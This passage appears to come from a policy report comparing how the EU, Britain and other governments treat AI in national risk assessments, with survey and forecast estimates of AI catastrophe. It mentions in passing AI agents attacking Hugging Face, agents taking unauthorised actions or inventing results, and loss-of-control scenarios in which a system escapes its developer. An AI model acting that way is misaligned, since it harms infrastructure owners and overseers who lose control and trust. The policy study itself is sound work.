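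The European Commission promised that assessment on 26 March 2025 in its *European Preparedness Union Strategy*. It admitted that EU crisis management was mostly reactive and lacked an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their knock-on effects. The new assessment is to cover every kind of hazard and combine national assessments with scientific research, satellite data, intelligence from member states and information from businesses. It would inform discussions among the commissioners, alongside a "crisis dashboard" that brings together warnings from different sectors.

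A joint assessment would be especially useful for AI because one failure could affect many countries at once. Suppose each of the EU's 27 members has an independent 1 per cent chance of a severe flood. The chance that at least one country floods is about 24 per cent, but the other 26 can usually send help. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in widely used AI software disrupts all 27. The expected number of affected countries is 0.27 in both cases, but after an AI failure no member would have help to spare. Each national assessment would put both risks at 1 per cent, so only a joint assessment would show this difference.

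The European Commission later said in a progress report on disaster resilience that it planned the assessment for 2026. It is unclear whether officials have completed it. In November 2026, the Commission announced measures including guidance on how households can manage for 72 hours without help and an annual Preparedness Day starting in October 2027, according to Portal Obronny's *Plecak przetrwania i edukacja od małego. UE chce przygotować nas na kryzysy*.

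Even if the assessment is finished, it might not be published. The strategy says only that the Commission will present it to the European Parliament and the Council "when relevant". The assessment would draw partly on intelligence, so officials would have a good reason to keep parts of it secret. But if they published nothing, outsiders could not check how it treated AI, and local emergency planners would gain little from it.

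### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and could significantly affect the EU market, rather than as a risk to a particular country. The effect can come from how widely people use a model, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread through the products and services that companies build on the model.

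The Act therefore starts with a model and places duties on its developer whether or not the model ever causes an emergency, whereas a national risk assessment usually starts with an event.

Some national risks from AI would not count as systemic under the Act. If every hospital in a country used the same AI program to schedule operations, its failure could cause a national emergency, even if the program was far less capable than a frontier model. A model could also pose a systemic risk to the EU as a whole but matter little to a country where few organisations used it.

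Irish officials use "systemic risk" differently from the AI Act. NCSC-IE's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* covers systemic cyber threats to the state, its critical infrastructure and their supply chains. According to the AI assessment that followed in 2026, the earlier document identified AI as a systemic risk. Here the term describes a technology that could weaken many connected organisations, including through fairly ordinary software. The Irish use of the term and the AI Act's may therefore cover different models.

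### Where AI gets its own entry

The table compares these countries with Britain and the United States. It omits Australia because, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the country had no national risk assessment in September 2025.

| Country | Latest edition | How analysts compare risks | Period | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Government-wide risk analysis, October 2026 | Experts score scenarios for likelihood and impact | The coming years | An amplifier in the separate 2024 analysis of AI |
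| Ireland | Strategic National Risk Assessment, 2024 | Officials list risks under five headings | The coming years | Own entry, shared with other advanced technologies |
| Canada | *Disruptions on the Horizon*, 2024 | About 500 people rate likelihood and impact | Respondents estimate when each disruption could occur | Own entry, ranked sixth |
| United Kingdom | National Risk Register, July 2026 | Departments score scenarios for likelihood and impact | 2 or 5 years | An amplifier; own entry in the separate, unscored analysis of chronic risks |
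| United States | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, October 2024 | Researchers compare hazards, only some with a numerical likelihood | 30 years | One of six hazards, without a probability |

AI is most likely to get its own entry when a government lists trends, technologies or broad hazards. None of those entries includes a published probability of AI causing a disaster within a fixed period. The Canadian survey comes closest, because respondents rated how likely an AI disruption was compared with other disruptions. Officials who score specific events for emergency planners, and intelligence services that study threats from attackers, tend to describe AI as something that makes those events or threats worse.

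Britain is the best evidence that the type of document explains more about how governments treat AI than national circumstances do. Its government gave AI an entry in its analysis of chronic risks but not among the scored emergencies in its register. Differences in exposure to AI can't explain this, because both documents cover the same country. The wider comparison is limited to five wealthy democracies, and their documents date from different years, so some of the differences may reflect what officials knew about AI when they wrote.

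A government that scores scenarios can still include AI. Experts who applied the British method to AI in Australia estimated the likelihood of several threats, including loss of control. They could do so because they first defined the threats they wanted to score. AI is left out of a scored assessment when officials choose which events get a scenario, before any scoring begins.

National circumstances have more influence on how a government handles the subject of AI. Congress passed a law requiring the American study. Ireland had published its strategic list almost every year, but only by custom, so the government could let it lapse.

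## Parliamentary scrutiny and campaigns to add AI to risk registers

Officials choose which events get a scenario before they score anything, so people outside government who want AI on the register have to influence that choice. In Britain, outsiders have had more success changing how risks are assessed than which risks are listed. After a House of Lords committee criticized the whole system in 2021, officials lengthened the assessment period for accidents and published much more detail. Requests about AI have led to ministerial answers and a new Cabinet committee, but not to a scored entry.

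### The Lords report of 2021

The Lords set up the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in October 2020. Its members heard 85 witnesses, some of them on AI, and read a version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). They also met two successive ministers in private to suggest changes to it. Campaign groups don't have this access, so they have to argue about the NSRA without reading it.

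In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the House of Lords committee concluded that the assessment had a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". Members blamed this partly on the two-year assessment period, which then applied to every risk. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had defended the period because forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. But Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

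Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute suggested that assessors also record the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. The committee took up the idea and recommended more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks. Members also read the NSRA and thought much of it did not need to be secret.

| Recommendation in 2021 | 2023 register | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
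| Assess risks over five years | Done for accidents and natural hazards, not for attacks | No change |
| Review risks every year, and fast-changing ones more often | Move to rolling updates | Several updates a year inside government |
| Add a 15-year assessment for chronic and low-likelihood risks | Short passages on four chronic risks | Unscored analysis of chronic risks; no published equivalent for unlikely ones |
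| Present several scenarios for a risk | Done for some risks | Wider use under review |
| Plot impact against vulnerability as well as likelihood | Not done | Early work on a pilot of a similar idea |
| Publish everything except where national security is at stake | Mostly done | Some items still secret or grouped |

The committee got most of what it wanted on openness, part of what it wanted on assessment periods, and least on unlikely but extreme risks, which would include the gravest AI outcomes.

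The committee was only partly responsible for the changes in the table. The Cabinet Office had asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method eleven months before the Lords reported, and the Academy recommended several of the same changes. In its formal response, the UK Government said it had separately identified many of the improvements through its own reviews and other reports. The minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, later told the House of Lords that the committee and the Academy had both informed the new assessment.

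She also told the House of Lords that ministers had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part", a generous count because it includes partial acceptances. Governments like to show that they were already acting, and committees want credit for changes. The evidence fits the view that the committee played a modest role by adding public pressure for changes that some insiders, including Vallance, already wanted.

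### Questions about AI

As an opposition MP in August 2023, Darren Jones complained about the register's brief treatment of AI and asked for a ministerial committee to track the risk. In July 2026, as a minister, he gave the Annual Resilience Statement and presented a register that still classed AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Officials had written much more about AI since 2023, so part of his complaint no longer applied. By September he had left office and was calling for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

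Parliamentarians who ask whether the government has assessed the gravest AI risks tend to get the same few sentences. When Baroness Eaton asked in October 2025 about a risk assessment of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government that AI might "present new risks for which the UK needs to be prepared". Narayan used the same words in January 2026, when an MP asked about the risks of AI in general.

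In her answer to Eaton, Lloyd also referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence. She repeated the phrase in December in reply to a similar question from Lord Robathan (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On the same day Narayan told an MP that AI could pose "novel risks" by behaving in unintended ways, and he gave almost the same answer the following March.

Departments agree on standard wording for replies so that ministers don't contradict one another. But an MP can learn little from it, because officials could substantially revise their assessment without changing the wording.

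In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, got a more useful answer by asking a narrower question about loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. Jarvis made no commitment, but he said the science department's own register already contained such scenarios.

Ministers also answer questions about preparedness by describing work under way. On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet Office answered a question about AI and critical infrastructure by saying it was working closely with the operators (UK Parliament, 2026). Eight days later a minister told the Lords that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. These answers are evidence of activity, but MPs can't tell from them whether any department has changed a scenario.

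### Committees in 2026

Select committees can call witnesses and publish recommendations, so ministers find them harder to put off than a single MP. But in 2026 the main committees that dealt with AI mostly asked for things other than a register entry.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights from AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It questioned the AI minister in February, and the UK Parliament transcript shows that its members planned to ask him about testing models before release. In September it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It is unclear whether the government has replied. A regulator could make an accident less likely, but the bill would not by itself give emergency planners a scenario to prepare for.

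The same month, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. His October plans for incident reporting addressed part of her letter, although he may have been preparing them before she wrote.

A second Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, published *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November. The committee said that existing plans deal with single emergencies and neglect a "polycrisis", in which several happen at once or set one another off. It quoted the head of MI5, who had said that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. This matches the government's view of AI as an amplifier of other risks, and none of the recommendations in the report's summary mentions AI.

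Some of the recommendations show how little the 2021 committee achieved on other subjects. It had asked for a chief risk officer and a public brochure on preparing for emergencies. Five years later, the new committee asked for a chief resilience officer. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that it also asked for information booklets for every household. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that the Cabinet Office said it would review the recommendations and pointed to its existing public campaign.

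### What the campaigners want

Most campaigners who warn of catastrophic AI risk want legislation. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary. They wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, called for off switches in models and global "tripwires" that would trigger testing. The science department replied that AI was already regulated and that its approach could keep pace with the technology.

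LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in Britain, with AISI as the regulator. It argues that companies intend to build systems that their own staff do not know how to control. The article compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, which both have entries on the register, but it uses the comparison to argue for a ban and does not ask for an AI entry. A plan for hospitals and councils would seem to be of little use against a technology that could kill everyone.

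Other groups have asked for changes closer to emergency planning. When AI first appeared in the register in 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience offered to help identify chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity", as CSO reported. It did not contest the government's classification of AI as a chronic risk. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants a pause in frontier development, used its evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to ask for incident reports to record AI's involvement. The group says it also helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 and a letter that more than 60 politicians signed.

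| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenarios in the register | Iqbal Mohamed | None in the July edition |
| Assessment of chronic AI risks | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Published in July 2025, without scores |
| A ministerial committee on AI risk | Darren Jones | Announced in November 2026 |
| AI recorded in incident reports | PauseAI UK | Ministers promised wider incident reporting in October 2026 |
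| Binding rules for developers | ControlAI and its supporters | None in the October plans |
| A ban on superintelligence | Author of the LabourList article | None; the Prime Minister wants international safeguards |

Most of the requests that produced results were for assessment, reporting and coordination, which were easier for ministers to accept than a ban. These were also the steps officials were most likely to have taken without being asked.

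### How much the pressure achieved

PauseAI UK asked for better incident reporting in January 2026, and ministers announced amendments in October. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between those dates, so the order of events proves little about the campaign's influence. As an illustration, suppose that after the attack ministers had an 80 per cent chance of acting without a campaign and a 90 per cent chance with one. The campaign would then have been decisive in about one in nine of the cases in which ministers acted. If there had been no attack and the chances were 5 and 15 per cent, it would have been decisive in two out of three. The campaign adds ten percentage points in both scenarios, but an outsider who sees only the result can't tell which one applies.

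Ministers had other reasons to act by November. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham described a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "enabled using AI tools". He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He announced the AI Cabinet Committee at the same hearing, more than three years after Jones had asked for something similar. The recent attacks and AISI's letter explain the timing much better than Jones's request does.

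Burnham also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet. This is unusually direct evidence that persuasion worked, but he did not say who persuaded him. It could have been officials, other ministers, AI companies or campaigners.

Andy Burnham's plans overlap with some of what campaigners want. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he wants developers to report incidents and independent experts to check how companies manage risk. He intends to seek agreement through the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

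### Other parliaments

The US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk, which is a stronger method than a written question. The law led to RAND's study, but not necessarily to the response plan it also requires.

Members of other parliaments ask questions much as British MPs do. In a Dutch Senate question, Nicolaï cited a specific official judgement and new evidence, the Hugging Face attack, so ministers would find it hard to answer with general remarks about the benefits of AI.

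In Singapore, the MP Darryl David asked about possible damage to defence, finance and transport from "rogue sentient AI". The digital ministry replied that there was no evidence that today's systems were sentient and that it had not studied sentient AI specifically (MDDI, 2026). Because the question was about "sentient" AI, the ministry could begin with a point that has little bearing on the danger, since an AI agent could stop a payment system without being conscious.

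### Evidence and lobbying

The main objection to these campaigns is that a risk register should follow evidence. If officials added a risk whenever enough politicians signed a letter, the register would reflect which campaigns were best organised, and local planners would spend time on the wrong emergencies. Officials also could not simply follow Parliament, because it has pressed them in both directions. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that a Lords committee warned in 2024 that fear of catastrophe was holding back Britain's AI ambitions.

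Campaigners can reply that they and sceptics disagree about what counts as evidence. The House of Lords Library describes the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. Sceptics can cite this uncertainty as a reason to wait for data, and campaigners can cite it as a reason to prepare for a wide range of outcomes. Asking officials to follow the evidence can't settle the disagreement, because there is no long record of accidents.

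The pandemic shows how an assessment can go wrong when officials rely on past events. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the 2021 committee, recalled that the government had expected a coronavirus outbreak to cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, in January 2023, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Anyone who had lobbied for a larger coronavirus scenario in 2019 would have seemed to be arguing against the evidence.

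This example is of limited use to campaigners because supporters of any neglected risk could cite it. Campaigners still need a reason to put AI ahead of the other risks. By late 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had given them a better reason than letters and expert warnings had.

The 2021 committee's report supports much of the case for taking extreme risks seriously, but the committee also thought the NSRA was too long and grew with every edition. It wanted officials to organise the assessment around common consequences, such as a loss of power, with a short separate list for risks that are exceptionally severe or need specialised planning. Most AI risks would then be covered under common consequences rather than listed separately. An escaped AI agent could reasonably go on the short list, because ordinary cyber plans don't cover stopping one.

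## Government rankings compared with expert and forecaster estimates

Governments have published no probability of an AI disaster within a fixed period, but researchers have asked hundreds of people for one. The answers for roughly the next five years range from under 0.1 per cent to over 20 per cent. Much of this range comes from differences in how the researchers defined a disaster, so low and high figures from different surveys don't always conflict.

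### Forecasts of deaths in the millions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two rates of progress.

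| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, more than to pandemics, nuclear war and every other cause combined. If progress is slow, the estimate is about 30 per cent.

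The institute held a forecasting tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the tournament's estimate of roughly 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, they give estimates of 0.01 per cent from superforecasters and 0.35 per cent from experts. The experts' figure is between the 2026 figures for the slow and rapid scenarios, so experts had not clearly become more alarmed, although the 2026 forecast covers fewer years.

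American security professionals gave somewhat higher figures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 of them, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Forty per cent thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

A third of respondents expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. That figure is the share who expected the event, not the probability the group assigned to it. Sixty-one per cent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Respondents answered before the incidents of July 2026 became public.

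The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) take sole responsibility for the analysis in *AI and the Future of National Security*, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. A larger sample doesn't correct for bias if people who worry about AI are more willing to answer, though the foreword claims that a sample of over 100 was large enough to avoid too much bias in either direction.

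### Broader definitions of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

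For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent if governments and companies took no new measures. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, and for AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks, at 21 per cent. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, both probabilities fell to 12 per cent, but the probability stayed above 5 per cent for all 24 risks.

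Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a comparable scale to democracy, rights or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But an expert who expected a cyber attack that caused more than $100 billion in losses and no deaths could have given the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure.

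Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If they were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. The categories also overlap, so a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both of the highest-rated risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16 to 18 per cent by then. The forecasters' most common explanations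 were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyber attacks, which resemble the emergencies British planners already consider.

More than 1,300 experts ranked risks by severity for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. They placed "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Extreme weather rose from fourth to first. The ranks don't measure probability, and AI also contributes to misinformation and cyber insecurity, which ranked second and sixth over two years. Still, the size of the change suggests that an official could reasonably give AI a low priority when looking only two years ahead, but not when looking ten years ahead.

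### Australian experts use the British method

In August 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors published the closest equivalent to a set of British risk scores for AI. It asked 64 specialists in AI, policy, security and law to assess five threats to Australia over five years. Its submission to a government consultation, *Horizon 2* (2025), sets out the threats and many of the results.

| Threat | What happens | Median likelihood of at least moderate harm | Share of experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happened |
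|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | An agent makes errors or invents results while trying to do its task | 55% or more | 48% |
| Unauthorised actions | An agent pursues a goal its user did not set | About 40–50% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a published model | 55% or more | 67% |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out attacks that used to need expertise | 40–50% | 77% |
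| Loss of control | A system escapes its developer's control | 10–20% | 74% |

The median expert rated the consequences of losing control of AI as catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. In The Strategist, the organisers compared this risk with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. They placed the other AI threats near attacks on critical infrastructure or large CBRN attacks, and ranked all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport.

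The comparison with a pandemic depends on combining the experts' separate answers on likelihood and severity. Their 10–20 per cent likelihood was for moderate or greater harm, which starts at nine deaths or A$20 million, whereas British assessors estimate the likelihood of the severe scenario itself. If half of the harmful losses of control were catastrophic, the likelihood of a catastrophic one would be 5–10 per cent, still in the pandemic's band. If only one in ten were, it would be 1–2 per cent, one band lower.

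The exercise also assessed the likelihood of deliberate misuse over five years, whereas the British method uses two. If the annual risk is constant, a 40–50 per cent chance over five years is equivalent to 18–24 per cent over two, so the likelihood score for dangerous capabilities would fall from 5 to 4. The low threshold for harm inflates the other scores too, because a single badly supervised AI agent could cost a large company A$20 million.

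The organisers had a cause to promote. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release, used the results to argue for an Australian AI Act while ministers were divided over regulation. Good Ancestors had helped to organise the Australians for AI Safety campaign. The organisers' advocacy doesn't invalidate the scores, but the experts who agreed to take part may have been more worried than others in their fields.

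### The estimates on the register's scales

If the hazard is constant, a probability *P* over *N* years converts to 1 − (1 − *P*)^(5/N) over five years. The 2022 estimate of a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 covered 78 years, so it converts to 0.195 per cent. That is just inside the register's lowest likelihood band, which ends at 0.2 per cent, but extinction is at the highest impact level.

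The next table converts the main estimates on the assumption that Britain's share of any global harm equals its share of the world's population (a little under 1 per cent) or economy (about 3 per cent).

| Estimate | Harm | Chance over five years | Likelihood score | Impact score in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | Human extinction | 0.2% | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.09% | 1 | 5 |
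| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1.1% | 3 | 5 |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 5% by 2050 | At least 10 million deaths | 1% | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest-rated risk | A million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | 21.5% | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 16–18% | 4 | 1 to 4 |

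Location matters most for the smaller events. A global loss of $100 billion would cost Britain about $3 billion if it were spread evenly across the world economy, a significant rather than catastrophic impact. An accident that killed 50 people would probably happen in another country. If Britain suffered one in 20 of the smaller events, its chance of suffering one over about five years would be under 1 per cent.

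A constant hazard is a convenient assumption, but the hazard may grow, in which case more of the risk by 2100 comes late in the century and the chance over the next five years is smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave figures for both 2030 and 2100, so the assumption can be checked against them. Under a constant hazard, the experts' estimate of 10 per cent by 2100 with rapid progress would imply 0.6 per cent by 2030, but they gave 1 per cent. They seem to think that if AI advances quickly, the danger will come relatively early.

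A risk with a low likelihood score can still have a large expected loss. A 0.195 per cent chance that everyone in Britain dies amounts to about 135,000 expected deaths. If 1 per cent of the cases in the register's pandemic scenario were fatal, a likelihood of 5–25 per cent would amount to between 17,000 and 86,000 expected deaths. By this measure, extinction from AI would rank above a pandemic even though it was at least 25 times less likely. If the extinction estimate were ten times too high, expected deaths from AI would be slightly below the lower figure for the pandemic.

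### Why the numbers differ

Differences in how harm is defined probably explain more of the spread than any other factor. Saeri and colleagues' highest figure is about 60 times the tournament experts' estimate for 2030. They attribute the difference partly to their threshold of a million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the tournament. A loss of $100 billion also met their threshold, which lowered the bar further. They first set the loss at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year.

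The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The survey question had no end date, so the answers cannot be converted into a five-year likelihood.

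Survey samples also depend on whom researchers invite and who chooses to respond. The same paper reports a median of about 50 per cent from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, ten times the researchers' median. Of the 826 invitees whose replies the Delphi study's organisers could track, about 20 per cent completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which they may find especially worrying.

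The surveys are not independent of one another either. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian exercise. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian exercise, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of security professionals, both co-wrote the Delphi paper, and many of its authors also served on its panel. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has less obvious reason than a campaign group to exaggerate the danger, paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel.

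Officials have more reason to be cautious than anonymous survey respondents, because a department that published a figure such as "20 per cent" for a catastrophic risk would have to defend it to Parliament and show what it was doing in response. British assessors also exclude highly unlikely extremes, and RAND left survey estimates of extinction out of its summary table. Because these practices omit estimates rather than lower them, a reader can't measure how far the British government disagrees with the experts. The Dutch intelligence services disagree more openly, calling the chance that AI taking control over people would affect national security "very small".

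### The disagreement that remains

Some of the gap persists when people answer the same question. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger this century. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, which different thresholds or periods can't explain. If the hazard were constant, the chance over five years would be about 1.4 per cent for the concerned group and under 0.01 per cent for the sceptics, giving likelihood scores of 3 and 1.

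Part of the dispute is about how fast AI will progress. The security professionals' median best guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 among the experts on its panel, assuming AGI arrives this century. The definitions may differ, but someone who expects such systems in 2032 will naturally see more danger in a five-year assessment period than someone who expects them in 2050.

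Many people are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. Forecasters also disagree widely about risks other than AI. When three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the ten-year risk of an unintentional biological or chemical catastrophe, their answers ranged from 0.8 to 10 per cent.

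### The case that the experts are wrong

No expert has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their panel for knowledge of AI risks rather than skill at forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Experts who know how a model might fail may also not know how well a bank or a government would recover.

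The wording of a question can change people's estimates considerably. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report after an outside reader found an error in how it had framed a question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. A government that entered such estimates in a risk register would give them more authority than they deserve.

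Ministers also could not work out what to do from a high probability alone. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports what 24 American experts thought of 11 types of measure in early 2025. The experts had little confidence in most of them and considered mandatory safety standards among the least promising. Officials could therefore reasonably spend their time on emergencies they know how to reduce.

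### The case that governments are wrong

Even the sceptics' figures are high enough to matter. The tournament's lowest estimate was a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Britain's proportionate share would be 6.9 million deaths, which at that probability is about 690 expected deaths. An event with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people would have a place on the matrix with only 49 expected deaths. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.001 per cent. That is a reason to publish a range, as officials already do for digital resilience failure.

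MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's website, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Britain's register already lists a pandemic and a failure of the water supply in a likelihood band that includes that figure, so officials do contemplate risks of that size. A high estimate for AI is a stronger argument for prevention than the same estimate for a pandemic, because companies and governments decide which AI systems to build and release, whereas people can't simply decide to have no new pathogens.

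The experts' higher estimates may also be out of date, and too low. Many of the security professionals said they had recently had to revise their predictions, and their survey closed before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack is only weak evidence about the chance of millions of deaths, though.

The governments' position is weakest on disasters short of extinction. Experts and superforecasters disagree widely about extinction, but both groups think an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050, and the superforecasters are slightly more confident. Such an event would not require superintelligence, since an AI error in a power or hospital system could be enough. Planners therefore have good reason to write a scenario for such an event even if they dismiss every forecast of human extinction.
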